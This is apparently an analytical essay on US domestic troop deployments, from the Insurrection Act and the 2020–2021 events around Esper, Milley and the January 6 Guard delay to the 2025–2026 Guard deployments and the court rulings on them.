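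If Walker and his officers had routinely refused domestic missions, the court's order might have gone unenforced. Segregationists also accused Eisenhower of turning the army against an American community, which sounds like the abuse Parsons wants officers to resist. An officer in Little Rock could at least see that he was enforcing a court's ruling, but many emergencies involve no court order.

In 1992, for example, riots broke out in Los Angeles after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. More than fifty people died. California's governor asked for federal help, and President George H. W. Bush federalized the state's National Guard and sent soldiers and marines. Military officers who refused to deploy in such a case would be overriding both the governor and the president, and residents would suffer the consequences.

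Not sending troops can also damage an election. In September 1875, Governor Adelbert Ames of Mississippi asked President Ulysses Grant for troops to stop white paramilitaries from killing and intimidating Black voters (Villanueva, 2026, *American Troops at the Polls*). Grant had sent troops against the Ku Klux Klan in South Carolina in 1871, but this time he did not intervene, and the paramilitaries' party won.

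Other deployments make a stronger case for refusal. In 1894 President Grover Cleveland used the Insurrection Act to break the Pullman railway strike over the objections of the governor of Illinois. The general in charge said that anyone who disobeyed was "a public enemy" to be destroyed, and about thirty people died. These cases suggest that officers need to judge each mission, since a rule against all domestic deployment would have blocked the protection of the Little Rock students as well as the attack on the strikers.

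### Proposals for reform

Reformers mostly want Congress to narrow the Insurrection Act and limit how long a president can use it without congressional approval. In 2024 a bipartisan group convened by the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers and judges, proposed replacing the Act's vague conditions for using it with narrower ones. The president would have to consult the governor, report to Congress within 24 hours and withdraw the troops after 30 days unless Congress renewed his authority. Other reformers want the law to explicitly allow judges to review a president's decision to invoke the Act.

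Narrower triggers would make some dangerous orders unlawful, as Schake recommends. The time limit would be much less useful against a self-coup, because a president can close a legislature in one night or disrupt an election in a day.

Democrats in Congress have also proposed limits on using troops in elections. In June 2026 they reportedly tried to bar spending on troop deployments to seize ballots or voting machines, but Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee blocked the measure. A separate bill would require a joint resolution of Congress before a president could use the "armed enemies" exception.

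Some opponents think Congress lacks the power to impose such limits. The Center for Immigration Studies' *Don't Fear the Insurrection Act* quotes Eisenhower's attorney general, who had "grave doubts" that Congress could restrict the president's constitutional power to enforce the laws and preserve the peace. This objection seems too sweeping, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to provide for calling forth the militia. The objection is stronger when the president relies on his own authority to repel an attack or protect federal property.

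A more practical worry is that limits designed for a reckless president would also bind one who was protecting people's rights. If the law required a governor's consent, Faubus could have vetoed the deployment to Little Rock. Requiring only consultation avoids this problem, but a 30-day limit might not. Eisenhower's order federalized the Arkansas Guard for "an indefinite period", so he would have had to ask Congress to renew his authority, and southern senators would have tried to block the vote. Reformers could reduce that risk by guaranteeing a quick vote, but Congress might still vote against renewal.

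Limits on one power may also lead presidents to rely on another. Kavanaugh warned that the ruling on section 12406 could lead presidents to invoke the protective power and use regular troops more often than the Guard. If Congress narrowed the Insurrection Act but did not address the claim to a protective power, a president might send the same soldiers and describe them as guards for federal buildings.

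## What US military leaders did in 2020 and January 2021

President Donald Trump considered invoking the Insurrection Act in June 2020, and after he lost the November election, some of his allies urged him to use troops to overturn the result. He did not invoke the act or use troops for that purpose. Several officials and officers later said they had helped restrain him, but most of the evidence about their role comes from their own testimony and memoirs.

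The written record is incomplete. Ryan McCarthy, then the Army secretary, recalled that instructions to the National Guard in Washington in the summer of 2020 were "just all verbal back and forth". His testimony appears in the House January 6 Select Committee's *DC National Guard Preparation for and Response to January 6th*, an appendix to its final report on the attack on the Capitol. The committee had memos, emails and handwritten notes for January 2021, but the Pentagon wiped the phones of top officials as they left office, deleting key records from 6 January, Air Force Times (2022) reports.

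### The argument over troops in June 2020

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, protests spread across the country and some turned violent. On 1 June Trump met his advisers in the Oval Office. Attorney General William Barr told the January 6 committee that Trump was furious about reports that he had sheltered in the White House bunker, called everyone in front of him a loser, and brought up the Insurrection Act. Barr considered the act a last resort.

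Defense Secretary Mark Esper wrote in his memoir that Trump wanted 10,000 active-duty troops on the capital's streets and asked about the protesters, "Can't you just shoot them?" Trump has called this a lie. In a deposition in April 2022, Esper said that he and others had to dissuade Trump from using active-duty troops, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). Barr's testimony supports Esper's account of the argument about troops, but Esper is the main witness for the remark about shooting.

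The Intercept (2022) describes the remark as a request to open fire. Even by Esper's account, though, Trump asked a question and his advisers talked him out of the idea; they did not refuse an order. Trump settled for Guard troops in the streets, while active-duty units waited at bases outside the city.

That evening federal agents used force to drive protesters away from Lafayette Square, beside the White House. Trump then walked across the square to be photographed at a church, accompanied by Esper and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who was in combat uniform. The Interior Department's inspector general later found that the Park Police had already planned to clear the area to put up fencing, and that the evidence did not show they had cleared it for the president's walk. That finding is relevant to the police's conduct, but it does not address the objection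 to Milley's presence, which was that the country's most senior officer had appeared in a political photograph.

A Guard helicopter also flew low over protesters that night. The Army had approved the flights for observation. General Walter Piatt, the director of the Army staff, told the committee that the instruction "somehow got translated" into flying low and loud to deter looters. The pilot believed that this was his mission. Nobody had ordered him to intimidate a crowd, so no one higher in the chain of command had such an order to question.

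On 3 June Esper told reporters that he did not support invoking the Insurrection Act. According to Esper's memoir, as reported in *Trump blamed Esper for blocking use of Insurrection Act* (Brest, 2022), Trump blamed him for removing the option. Legally, Trump could still have dismissed Esper and issued the proclamation the next morning. If Esper's account is right, it is probably the best evidence from the period that a public statement changed what the president thought he could do, though again it comes from the man who made the statement.

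Maurer writes that senior military officers "firmly resisted" the administration's plans for using force at home in 2020, but in June much of the resistance came from civilians such as Esper and Barr. When cabinet members oppose a president, the dispute is mostly within the civilian leadership, so it doesn't raise the same worry about civilian control as a general's opposition would.

Milley's main public act was to apologize for being at Lafayette Square. In a recorded speech to National Defense University graduates on 11 June, he said that he should not have been there and that his presence had "created a perception of the military involved in domestic politics". Troops and the public could infer that he would try to avoid making the same mistake again.

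The less visible response had larger consequences. In mid-June Esper, McCarthy, Milley and Major General William Walker, who commanded the D.C. Guard, met to discuss what had gone wrong. Senior officials decided to supervise the force more closely, down to the tactical level. McCarthy concluded that the Guard should not respond to another civil disturbance without a "concept of operations", a plan from the top that set out exactly what the troops were to do. Walker told the committee that nobody had informed him of the change.

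### From the election to the eve of 6 January

Trump dismissed Esper on 9 November, six days after the election, and made Christopher Miller acting defense secretary. Two days later Milley received a signed order to withdraw all US forces from Afghanistan by 15 January. According to Milley's testimony in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan* (2021), the administration rescinded the order after officials discussed the risks, and on 17 November it ordered a reduction to 2,500 troops instead. The episode was unrelated to the election result, but it shows that an order could leave a written, dated record even when Trump's advisers talked him out of it.

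The proposals to use troops to change the election result are less well documented. Michael Flynn, a retired lieutenant general and Trump's former national security adviser, publicly suggested that the military could help "rerun" the election. Flynn, the lawyer Sidney Powell and others proposed that troops seize ballot boxes in some parts of the country, and the committee found that Trump considered it. A draft executive order dated 16 December, which Trump never signed, would have directed the defense secretary to seize voting machines. Two days later, Flynn and Powell made their case at the White House, where Trump's own lawyers argued against them.

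On the day of that meeting, McCarthy and General James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, issued a statement saying there was "no role for the U.S. military" in deciding an American election. A reporter had asked McCarthy whether the Army was planning to seize ballot boxes. McCarthy told the committee that saying nothing would "scare people", and that he expected to be fired for the statement. Nobody fired him, but he testified that someone implied he should not do it again.

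Ten former defense secretaries, including Esper, Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, published a letter on 3 January 2021 warning that involving the military in election disputes would be dangerous and that officials who did so could face criminal penalties. The signatories no longer had any authority, so they could not refuse orders themselves, but they could make obedience look riskier to the people who might receive an order.

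McCarthy had worked for five of the ten. He took the letter as a warning to be careful about everything the Army did on 6 January, when Congress would certify the result. "So we wanted to know where every soldier was by street corner," he said.

### The limits on the Guard

On 31 December Washington's mayor, Muriel Bowser, asked for Guard troops only to manage crowds at Metro stations and block traffic on 5 and 6 January. Much of the protest was planned for federal land, where she had no jurisdiction, and the Capitol Police had not formally requested troops.

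McCarthy was still reluctant. According to Walker, his first answer was "We're not doing it", because of how the military would look. McCarthy recalled that his main worry was the lack of a proper command structure. In an internal email of 1 January, an aide wrote that McCarthy wanted to make clear that the request "is NOT from the White House", which at least partly supports Walker's explanation.

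Miller approved the request on 4 January with strict conditions. The troops needed his personal authorization to have batons, helmets or body armour, or to make physical contact with protesters except in self-defence. A "quick reaction force" of 40 would wait at a base in Maryland for use as a last resort. The Army also kept all the troops west of Ninth Street, well away from the Capitol. McConville explained that the Army had no plan to put soldiers anywhere near the Capitol while Congress was certifying the election because it had said in the December statement that the military had no role in elections.

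Miller later testified that he had in mind fears that Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act "to politicize the military in an antidemocratic manner". His precautions made sense against that danger. The D.C. Guard already answered to the president, and on 5 January the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, wrote in an email that it would be on hand to "protect pro Trump people". Keeping the number of soldiers near Congress low limited how many Trump could redirect, but it also left fewer to protect Congress from anyone else.

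On the night of 5 January, the troops broke one of the rules by loading riot gear, including the forbidden batons, into their vehicles, where nobody would see it. One officer said they had been told to do this "on the down low". Walker knew, and said he was not going to leave his soldiers unprepared. This is the clearest case of disobedience in the committee's account of the Guard, and those who disobeyed wanted to be ready to help the police.

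### Three hours and nineteen minutes

The main events of 6 January, with the evidence for each, were these (all times are p.m.):

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **12:58** | Steven Sund, the Capitol Police chief, asks the House sergeant at arms for the Guard | Sund's recollection; the sergeant at arms recalled only a warning that a request might follow |
| **2:10** | The board that oversees the Capitol Police approves the request | Sund says he told his staff to mark the time |
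| **About 2:30** | Sund and city officials plead for troops on a call with Army generals | Participants agree that the call took place, but not on what the generals said |
| **3:04** | Miller approves sending the Guard | He and McCarthy agree on the approval, but understood it differently |
| **4:35** | McCarthy sends the order to go, through Brigadier General Chris LaNeve | Walker denies receiving it; his aide's handwritten notes mention LaNeve at 4:37 |
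| **5:09** | McConville tells Walker on a video call that he can go | Walker and McConville agree |
| **5:15** | The buses leave | Officers' testimony |
| **5:20 to 5:55** | The troops arrive | Official records and testimony differ; in a text message at 5:29 an officer says they are in the wrong parking lot |

Walker counted three hours and nineteen minutes of waiting. The Pentagon's delay began only when the request reached it, and by Sund's account he had already waited 71 minutes for his own board. The longest interval after that was from 3:04 to 4:35. McCarthy spent about 25 minutes of it assuring members of Congress that the Guard was coming, then 20 minutes at the city's police headquarters writing the kind of plan he had decided on after the summer. The plan never reached the troops, but Colonel Craig Hunter, the senior Guard officer on the ground, had already arranged with the police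 where the soldiers would go and who would meet them.

Hunter had started planning at 2:12. By 3:10 he had at least 135 people ready, and he thought they could have been in riot gear and walking towards the Capitol by about 3:40. The House January 6 Select Committee reports his estimate that the Guard could have arrived as much as an hour and a half earlier than it did, though still too late for the first breach. By the time the Guard arrived, most of the fighting had stopped, and the police assigned its members to guard people under arrest.

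McCarthy did not know about Hunter's preparations or that the soldiers had their equipment with them. He conceded that knowing "could have" sped up the approval. So the Guard's disobedience made the troops readier, but because it was secret, McCarthy underestimated their readiness when he wrote the plan.

Walker considered deploying without approval. His aide remembered him asking, "Should we just deploy now and resign tomorrow?" His lawyer advised him to wait, and he did. Miller said afterwards that Walker should have gone without approval, even if he lost his job for it. But at the time, Walker had two letters from his superiors restricting what he could do, one of them signed by Miller.

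### Competing explanations for the delay

Klehm's *Defense Department Inspector General Releases Report on January 6 Preparation and Response* (2021) reports that the inspector general found the Pentagon's actions "appropriate". He also concluded that officials "did not delay or obstruct" the response. *Guard Deployment Wasn't Intentionally Delayed on Jan. 6, House Committee Finds* (2022) compares that conclusion with the January 6 committee's. The committee called the delay in deploying the Guard "unnecessary and unacceptable" but found no evidence that it was intentional. It blamed a slow approval process, institutional caution and poor communication. Walker has disputed the inspector general's timeline (NGAUS, *DoD Reviews Jan. 6 Response*), and he told the committee that "decision paralysis" caused the delay.

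A later investigation by House Republicans was harsher, finding that McCarthy "intentionally delayed" the response and then lied to congressional leaders about it, according to TheBlaze, a conservative outlet. But the foreword to their report, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, describes intelligence, security and leadership failures at several levels.

Some of McCarthy's behaviour is hard to reconcile with a deliberate delay. He left the 2:30 call to run to Miller's office, arrived out of breath, and by his own account said, "We've got to go." Miller and McCarthy also understood what happened at 3:04 differently. Miller testified that he had given Walker "full authority in my mind", but McCarthy believed he had to brief Miller again before troops could leave for the Capitol, which he did not do until 4:32. Both positions appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Questions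 for Lieutenant General Walter E. Piatt* (2021). Such confusion can delay troops without anyone intending it. Still, the committee called the Pentagon's and the Guard's accounts of the timing irreconcilable, so it is hard to be very confident about what each man knew.

Fear of appearing political very probably slowed a lawful mission to protect Congress. Several people on the 2:30 call remembered Piatt objecting to the "optics" of soldiers at the Capitol. Piatt denies using the word, but agrees he said that sending the Guard was not his "best military judgment". He also told investigators that the Army had feared "military assets would be employed without military command". In an excerpt published by the Committee on House Administration, he said this fear "weighed in heavily when forces were requested".

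Much of the delay in sending the DC National Guard to the Capitol on January 6 came from rules the Pentagon had written earlier to keep soldiers away from the election. Those rules required a new plan and new approvals when there was little time for them. Army Secretary McCarthy spent more than half of the time between the 2:30 call and Army Chief of Staff McConville's "go" at 5:09 reassuring Congress, travelling and planning. The half-hour after 4:35 looks more like an ordinary failure to pass on a message.

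The Pentagon could have guarded against misuse without losing so much time by keeping its ban on new missions from the White House while letting Walker answer an emergency request from Congress. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin instead took over the approval of urgent requests from the city, so they no longer had to go through the Army secretary.

Trump could have ordered the Guard to the Capitol himself, but he called neither Miller nor McCarthy that day. Vice President Mike Pence did call, and Milley remembered him giving "unambiguous orders" to clear the building, though Miller noted that a vice president is not in the chain of command. Trump's defenders cite his earlier remarks about troops. According to Milley's testimony in a release from the Committee on House Administration, Trump told officials on 3 January to make sure there were enough troops for a safe event. Two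 days later he told Miller, "You're going to need 10,000 people." Miller regarded that as "banter" and said he never received an order from Trump to deploy the Guard on 6 January.

### Milley's calls to China and the nuclear meeting

Milley called General Li Zuocheng, his Chinese counterpart, on 30 October 2020 and again on 8 January 2021. The calls became public through *Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* summarizes their claims that the calls were secret and that Milley had promised to warn China first if he were ordered to attack.

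Milley gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a different account under oath. He said intelligence suggested that the Chinese feared an American attack, that he was certain Trump did not intend one, and that his job was to tell Li so. He testified that he made the October call at Esper's direction, with eight people sitting in, and the January call at China's request, with eleven. He also said that his staff circulated a record of the January call the same day and that he personally told Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, Meadows and Miller about it.

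If Milley's account is accurate, the calls were not secret, and reassuring a nuclear rival on the defense secretary's instructions is part of the chairman's job. Esper's role makes the October call much easier to defend than the January one. Milley said he had coordinated the January call with Miller's staff, but Miller said publicly that he had not authorized it. Milley did not list Trump among the people he told.

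The alleged promise is more serious, because a chairman who warned an enemy of an attack would be sabotaging the president's decision where no civilian could correct him. Milley told a House committee the next day that he would not "tip off any enemy", Task & Purpose reports. He acknowledged telling Li that if tensions rose there would be many calls between the two sides, and that he would probably call too. In context, he could have meant that no surprise attack was coming, but a listener could also have heard the promise described in the book.

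On 8 January House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called Milley to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Milley testified that he told her the president alone could order a launch but could not carry one out alone, and that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. The headline of Mediaite's *'Extraordinary Moment'* says he agreed with Pelosi that Trump was "crazy", but the text says only that he agreed with her account of the call.

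Milley then gathered key staff to go over the launch procedures. Woodward and Costa wrote that he told the officers to follow the process whatever anyone else said, reminded them that he was part of it, and had each confirm that they understood. Milley called the meeting a refresher, and said he immediately told Miller about Pelosi's call. He accepted that he was outside the chain of command, but said he was part of a "chain of communication" so that he could advise the president. CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021) reported memos in which he again denied trying to insert himself into the chain of command.

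Whether Milley exceeded his authority depends on what the officers thought he wanted. Reminding them to include him in the discussion would be consistent with his advisory role, but telling them to hold a valid launch order until he had joined would give the chairman a veto that Congress deliberately withheld. Maurer, who is broadly sympathetic to officers in this position, says Milley took steps "to insert himself" between the president's decision and its execution, which Milley denied doing.

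Smith objects to the popular defence of Milley's calls to China, which is that he "needed" to make them to prevent a war. On that view, stability depended on the judgement of an unelected officer, and Smith thinks the public should rely on constitutional institutions instead. Milley's own defence answers this objection better, because he claims he was following instructions.

On 12 January, Milley and the other Joint Chiefs sent the armed forces a memorandum calling the attack on the Capitol a direct assault on Congress and the constitutional process. They reminded troops to obey lawful orders and stated that Joe Biden would be inaugurated on 20 January as their next commander-in-chief. Congress had already certified the result, so the chiefs were not choosing between claimants to the presidency, but they were making clear to any soldier who sympathized with the rioters that the military's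 leaders opposed them.

### Whether anyone refused an order

In the table, "refusal" means only not carrying out an order. Few of these acts were refusals in that sense, though people often describe them as resistance. The last column shows whether Trump could still have gotten what he wanted.

| Act | Who | Kind | Could Trump still act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arguing against active-duty troops, 1 June** | Esper, Barr and others | Advice | Yes |
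| **Opposing the Insurrection Act, 3 June** | Esper | Public signal | Yes, at a higher political cost |
| **Apologizing for Lafayette Square, 11 June** | Milley | Public signal | Yes |
| **Warning against a full Afghan withdrawal, November** | Milley and others | Advice | Yes; the administration ordered a smaller one |
| **Statement on elections, 18 December** | McCarthy and McConville | Public signal | Yes, perhaps after replacing them |
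| **Letter of 3 January** | Ten former defense secretaries | Public signal | Yes |
| **Restricting the Guard, early January** | Miller and McCarthy | Procedural safeguard | Yes, by commanding the Guard himself |
| **Loading the batons, 5 January** | D.C. Guard officers | Refusal | The order was the Pentagon's, not his |
| **Calls to General Li** | Milley | Procedural safeguard, on his account | Yes, unless Milley would have warned China |
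| **Reviewing launch procedures, 8 January** | Milley | Procedural safeguard, on his account | Yes, unless officers would have waited for Milley |
| **Memorandum of 12 January** | The Joint Chiefs | Public signal | Yes, until his term ended |

Trump is not known to have ordered troops to keep him in office, so no military leader is known to have refused such an order. According to Democracy Now!, Milley told the January 6 committee of "indications" that Trump was considering unlawful orders. A draft order on voting machines came closest, but Trump did not sign it.

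The military did not stop a self-coup in 2020 by refusing to take part. At most, its defenders can claim that officers and defense officials discouraged Trump from trying. This is plausible because Trump had learned in June that his defense secretary would oppose him in public, and McCarthy's testimony suggests that someone above him disliked the December statement enough to warn him against making another.

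But Trump had other reasons to leave the draft unsigned, including his lawyers' opposition. He was also working through the courts, state officials and Congress on plans that needed no soldiers. The record does not show how much the Army's statement influenced him compared with these other factors. The case for deterrence is stronger for June, when Trump wanted troops and, by Esper's account, blamed a particular person when he did not get them.

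The record also does not show what the forces would have done if Trump had signed an order. It would have gone first to Miller, who wrote in May 2021 that no misuse of the military "was going to occur on my watch", but that claim was never tested. The clearest refusal of Trump's attempt to stay in office came from Pence, a civilian, who declined to reject electoral votes on 6 January.

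## The US troop deployments of 2025 and 2026

Between June and October 2025, President Trump ordered or arranged troop deployments to five American cities. The troops came from the National Guard, except for the Marines he sent to Los Angeles. He did not invoke the Insurrection Act for any of the deployments. In Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago, he federalized the Guard under section 12406 over the governors' objections. Tennessee's governor agreed to the Memphis deployment, and Washington, D.C., has no governor.

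| Place | Dates | Troops | Legal basis | Stated purpose | Governor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Los Angeles** | June to December 2025 | 4,000 Guard, 700 Marines | Section 12406 for the Guard | Protect federal staff and property | Opposed | Courts returned the Guard to the governor |
| **Portland** | From September 2025 | 200 Oregon Guard called up | Section 12406 | Protect federal staff and property | Opposed | Courts blocked it |
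| **Chicago area** | From October 2025 | 300 Illinois Guard, plus Texas Guard | Section 12406 | Protect federal staff and property | Opposed | Courts blocked it |
| **Memphis** | From October 2025 | About 150 expected at first | Title 32, under the governor | Reduce crime | Agreed | A state judge ruled against it in November 2025 but let it continue during an appeal |
| **Washington, D.C.** | From August 2025, authorized to January 2029 | About 800 at first, about 5,000 at the peak | President's command of the D.C. Guard; Title 32 for other states' troops | Reduce crime | None; the city sued | Continues during an appeal |

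### Los Angeles and the first rulings

Protests broke out in Los Angeles in June 2025 after federal immigration raids, and some protesters threw rocks at officers and damaged property. Trump called 4,000 members of the California Guard into federal service, and Governor Gavin Newsom sued. The government claimed that two of the conditions in section 12406 applied: there was a rebellion or a danger of one, and the president could not execute the laws with the "regular forces". Judge Charles Breyer of the federal district court in San Francisco found that neither condition applied, as Reason (2025) reports, and ordered the government to return the troops to Newsom.

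On 19 June three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended Breyer's order in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). They rejected the claim that the president's decision was "completely insulated from judicial review", according to JURIST's *US appeals court allows Trump to keep National Guard deployed in California* (2025). But they held that a court's review "must be highly deferential", as quoted in Reason's *Ninth Circuit* (2025), and that Trump had probably met the "regular forces" condition. Under this deferential standard, a judge who thinks the police could have coped must still uphold the call-up if the president could honestly have thought they could not.

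Breyer ruled against the government again on 2 September, after a three-day trial about what the troops had done. He found that they had broken the Posse Comitatus Act by setting up security perimeters, blocking traffic and controlling crowds. The Army's own training materials listed those activities as violations of the act, but the troops were also told that a "constitutional exception" allowed them when soldiers were protecting federal property or staff. A soldier who correctly objected that the activities were illegal would therefore have been told that the exception covered them. The Ninth Circuit suspended this ruling too, and in January 2026 it put the appeal on hold until it had decided related cases.

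By December only about 300 Guard members remained under federal control in Los Angeles. On 10 December Breyer ordered the government to return them to state control as well, writing that the administration wanted only one kind of check, "a blank one" (SFist's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Trump Must Return Control of National Guard* (2025)). Two days later the Ninth Circuit paused that part of his order.

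### Portland and Chicago

In Portland, Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, blocked the deployment in early October. A different panel of the Ninth Circuit suspended her order on 20 October in *Oregon v. Trump* (2025), relying on the June decision about Los Angeles. The majority said the district court had "substituted its own determination of the relevant facts" for the president's, as quoted in the conservative blog Hot Air's *Ninth Circuit Overturns Lower Court on Nat'l Guard Deployment ... Again* (2025).

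The Portland decision rested partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard*. The data concerned how many federal officers the government had needed to move to Portland. This mattered because a government that has to pull officers from other cities has a better claim to be "unable" to enforce the law without the Guard. The mistake also shows a practical weakness of deference, since judges who are supposed to accept most of the president's account of the facts have less reason to check it.

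Judge Jay Bybee, a member of the Ninth Circuit who had not sat on the panel, urged the court to rehear the case. He wrote that no threat to state sovereignty was greater than federal control over a state's domestic affairs. The court agreed and set aside the October decision. In November, Immergut ruled after a trial that the deployment violated both federal law and the Constitution. AlterNet's *'Facts mattered'* reports that the government appealed at once. In late January, it asked in a single sentence to drop the case. Oregon agreed not to object if Immergut's ruling stood.

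In Illinois, Trump federalized 300 Guard members on 4 October and sent Texas Guard members to Chicago the next day. The government said that protesters had obstructed, threatened and assaulted federal officers, and that there had been violent protests at an immigration facility in the suburb of Broadview. Judge April Perry issued a restraining order. On 16 October the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, let the troops remain in federal service but not deploy, an arrangement that lasted more than two months. The court found too little evidence for the deployment even under the Ninth Circuit's deferential standard, the Los Angeles Times reports.

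### The Supreme Court and "regular forces"

The government asked the Supreme Court to lift the bar on deployment. Until then, both sides had accepted that "regular forces" in section 12406 meant civilian federal officers. Perry had read the phrase to mean the regular military, but Illinois had not defended her reading on appeal. On 29 October the Court asked both sides to address what the phrase meant. In its letter, the government insisted on the civilian meaning, and Illinois now adopted Perry's reading.

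On 23 December the justices ruled six to three against the government. They thought the military reading was probably right, so the government had to show that soldiers could lawfully execute the laws in Illinois.

The government had long maintained that soldiers who protect federal staff and buildings are not "executing the laws", because otherwise the Posse Comitatus Act might forbid them to do it. But section 12406 lets the president call up the National Guard when he cannot execute the laws. The Supreme Court found it hard to see how protecting staff and buildings could count as executing the laws under section 12406 but not under the Posse Comitatus Act.

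Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the Court had decided the case on an argument Illinois had given up. He also thought Perry had read "unable" more strictly than people use the word. For example, a lawyer who has to argue another case on Tuesday may say she is unable to start a trial that day, even though she could physically turn up. If "unable" means strictly incapable and "regular forces" means the military, a president could not use the Guard in Chicago unless the entire US military would fail there. Alito added that the majority's reasoning seemed to let Guard members arrest immigrants but not protect federal officers from attack, even though Guard members are better suited to protecting officers.

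Alito is right in his last point that the result is odd, but much of the oddity comes from the government's own position that protection is not law enforcement. His complaint about procedure is stronger, since the Court reached a far-reaching interpretation without oral argument. Justice Brett Kavanaugh would have ruled against Trump only because the president had not yet determined that the military was unable to do the job. On that view, Trump might have been able to try again with a new finding.

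### The withdrawal and the Ninth Circuit's change of course

After the Illinois ruling, the Ninth Circuit asked the administration why Breyer's December order should stay paused. The administration withdrew its request for the pause, and on 31 December the court returned control of the California Guard to Newsom. Hours later Trump announced that he was removing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. According to the Davis Vanguard's *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard* (2026), he said that crime had fallen only because of the troops and that they might return "in a much different and stronger form". Newsom compared the statement to "you can't fire me, I quit".

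The order of events favours Newsom's account, but only of how the deployment ended. The Los Angeles force had shrunk from about 4,700 troops to 300 before the courts finally removed it.

The government then tried to drop its appeal against Breyer's original order. California opposed this in *Plaintiffs appellees opposition to motion to dismiss* (2026), citing cases where courts had refused to let a party drop an appeal to avoid an unwelcome precedent. On 23 October 2026 the same three judges who had sided with Trump in June 2025 refused to dismiss the appeal and ruled against him by two votes to one.

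Judge Jennifer Sung, a Biden appointee, wrote the opinion, and Judge Eric Miller, a Trump appointee, joined it. They applied the Supreme Court's reading of "regular forces" and then considered whether there had been a rebellion, which they took to mean a violent, armed, organized and open uprising against the government as a whole. They found that attacks during the protests fell far short of this. Trump's claim of a rebellion failed even the lenient test the panel had set in 2025, which required it to be "within a range of honest judgment". The majority also found that he had encroached on Congress's power to call forth the militia, and on California's rights under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

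Judge Mark Bennett, also a Trump appointee, dissented. According to RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), which is sympathetic to the administration, he thought the court should have let the government withdraw its appeal and left the constitutional questions for later. He has a point, since the troops had left ten months before and Somin, who opposed the deployment, concedes that the decision had little immediate effect. But if the government could always drop an appeal it expected to lose, it could use the same argument for its next deployment. The majority thought this possibility was reason enough to refuse, though it did not accuse the Justice Department of doing this.

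The ruling concerns preliminary relief rather than a final judgment, but it binds later panels in the Ninth Circuit.

In June 2025 a judge called the federalization of the California Guard illegal. A week later the appeals court called it probably legal, and sixteen months after that the same court called it illegal. A Guard member who refused to report that summer would have had to defend the refusal at a court-martial while the second ruling was in force. This supports Schake's view that soldiers should leave such questions to judges. It also shows a drawback of her approach, because the troops served in Los Angeles for about six months before the courts sent the last of them home.

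### Washington

The Washington deployment has outlasted the others because it has a different legal basis. Trump did not need section 12406, since the D.C. Guard already answers to him and state governors volunteered their troops. The troops have supported arrests, patrolled streets and helped clean up the city. In November 2025 a gunman shot two West Virginia Guard members near the White House, and one of them, Sarah Beckstrom, died the next day.

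That same month, Judge Jia Cobb found the deployment illegal. She accepted that the president may protect federal property and functions, but held that he could not use the D.C. Guard for general crime control or bring in other states' troops for it. In December three appeals judges unanimously paused her ruling. They thought Trump might succeed in arguing that he has "a unique power" over the Guard in the capital, according to ABC News' *Appeals court will hear arguments on National Guard deployment in nation's capital* (2026). They also said the city had not shown a continuing injury to its legal interests.

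AP (2026) reported that the appeals court opened a hearing on 14 October 2026 by asking the government whether a president's authority to make such deployments had any limits. The Justice Department argued that the troops supported federal law enforcement and had helped reduce violent crime. It warned that limits could hamper the use of the Guard at inaugurations, major protests and natural disasters. The city calls the deployment an illegal use of the military for policing and points out that crime was already falling when the troops arrived.

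William Banks, a law professor at Syracuse, thinks Washington, D.C., has at best a slim argument, based on the 1973 law that gave it limited self-government. Margaret Hu of William & Mary Law School sees another possible weakness in the government's case, because states that support the deployment say the president was responding to an emergency, and an emergency that lasts indefinitely is hard to defend. Fox 5 DC's *Brooke Pinto calls on 5 incoming governors to withdraw 628 National Guard* reported on 5 November that the court had not ruled and had no deadline.

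The mission has become more heavily equipped. Shorouk News (2026), citing memos obtained by AP, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved 60 military police vehicles, along with tactical vehicles and patrol boats, on 29 October. Troops may also carry rifles in some operations, though not inside Metro stations.

The Pentagon has authorized the National Guard mission in Washington until January 2029, when Congress will certify the next presidential election. In January 2021, Pentagon officials kept the Guard well away from the Capitol during certification so that Trump could not easily misuse it. Under the current authorization, thousands of soldiers could already be patrolling the city during the 2029 certification. They might protect Congress from another riot, but they would also be available to a president who wanted to interfere with the certification.

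### Governors who can call troops home

In November 2026, about 2,300 troops from 20 states, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands were serving in Washington, alongside 750 members of the D.C. Guard (Delaney, *D.C. Council member presses new Democratic governors to pull National Guard troops*). The out-of-state troops remain under their governors' command.

Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota has already used this power. He sent more than 100 Guard members to help with events for the country's 250th anniversary in the summer of 2026, then ordered them home after learning that they were patrolling neighbourhoods far from the area he had sent them to monitor. Other Democratic governors threatened to do the same, according to *Democratic governors threaten to pull their National Guard members from D.C.* (Lonsdorf, 2026).

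Walz's recall is the clearest refusal to cooperate with any of these deployments. He broke no law, and none of his soldiers had to disobey an order, because their own commander ordered them to leave.

After the November elections, D.C. Council member Brooke Pinto asked newly elected Democratic governors to recall their states' troops from Washington. Six of those states have a total of 662 troops there (Dempsey and Jaime, 2026, *Newly elected Democratic governors could bring troops home*). Georgia has 514, Iowa 110 and Alaska 34, while Nevada, Ohio and Texas together have four. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has criticized the mission but has not announced a recall. Iowa's governor-elect, Rob Sand, wants to consult military leaders and Guard members first.

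Even if all six governors recalled their soldiers in January, about 2,400 troops would remain, and Trump could ask friendly governors for replacements. A governor can withdraw his or her own state's soldiers from a mission, but recalls cannot end the mission unless most of the contributing governors order them. The president would still have the D.C. Guard.

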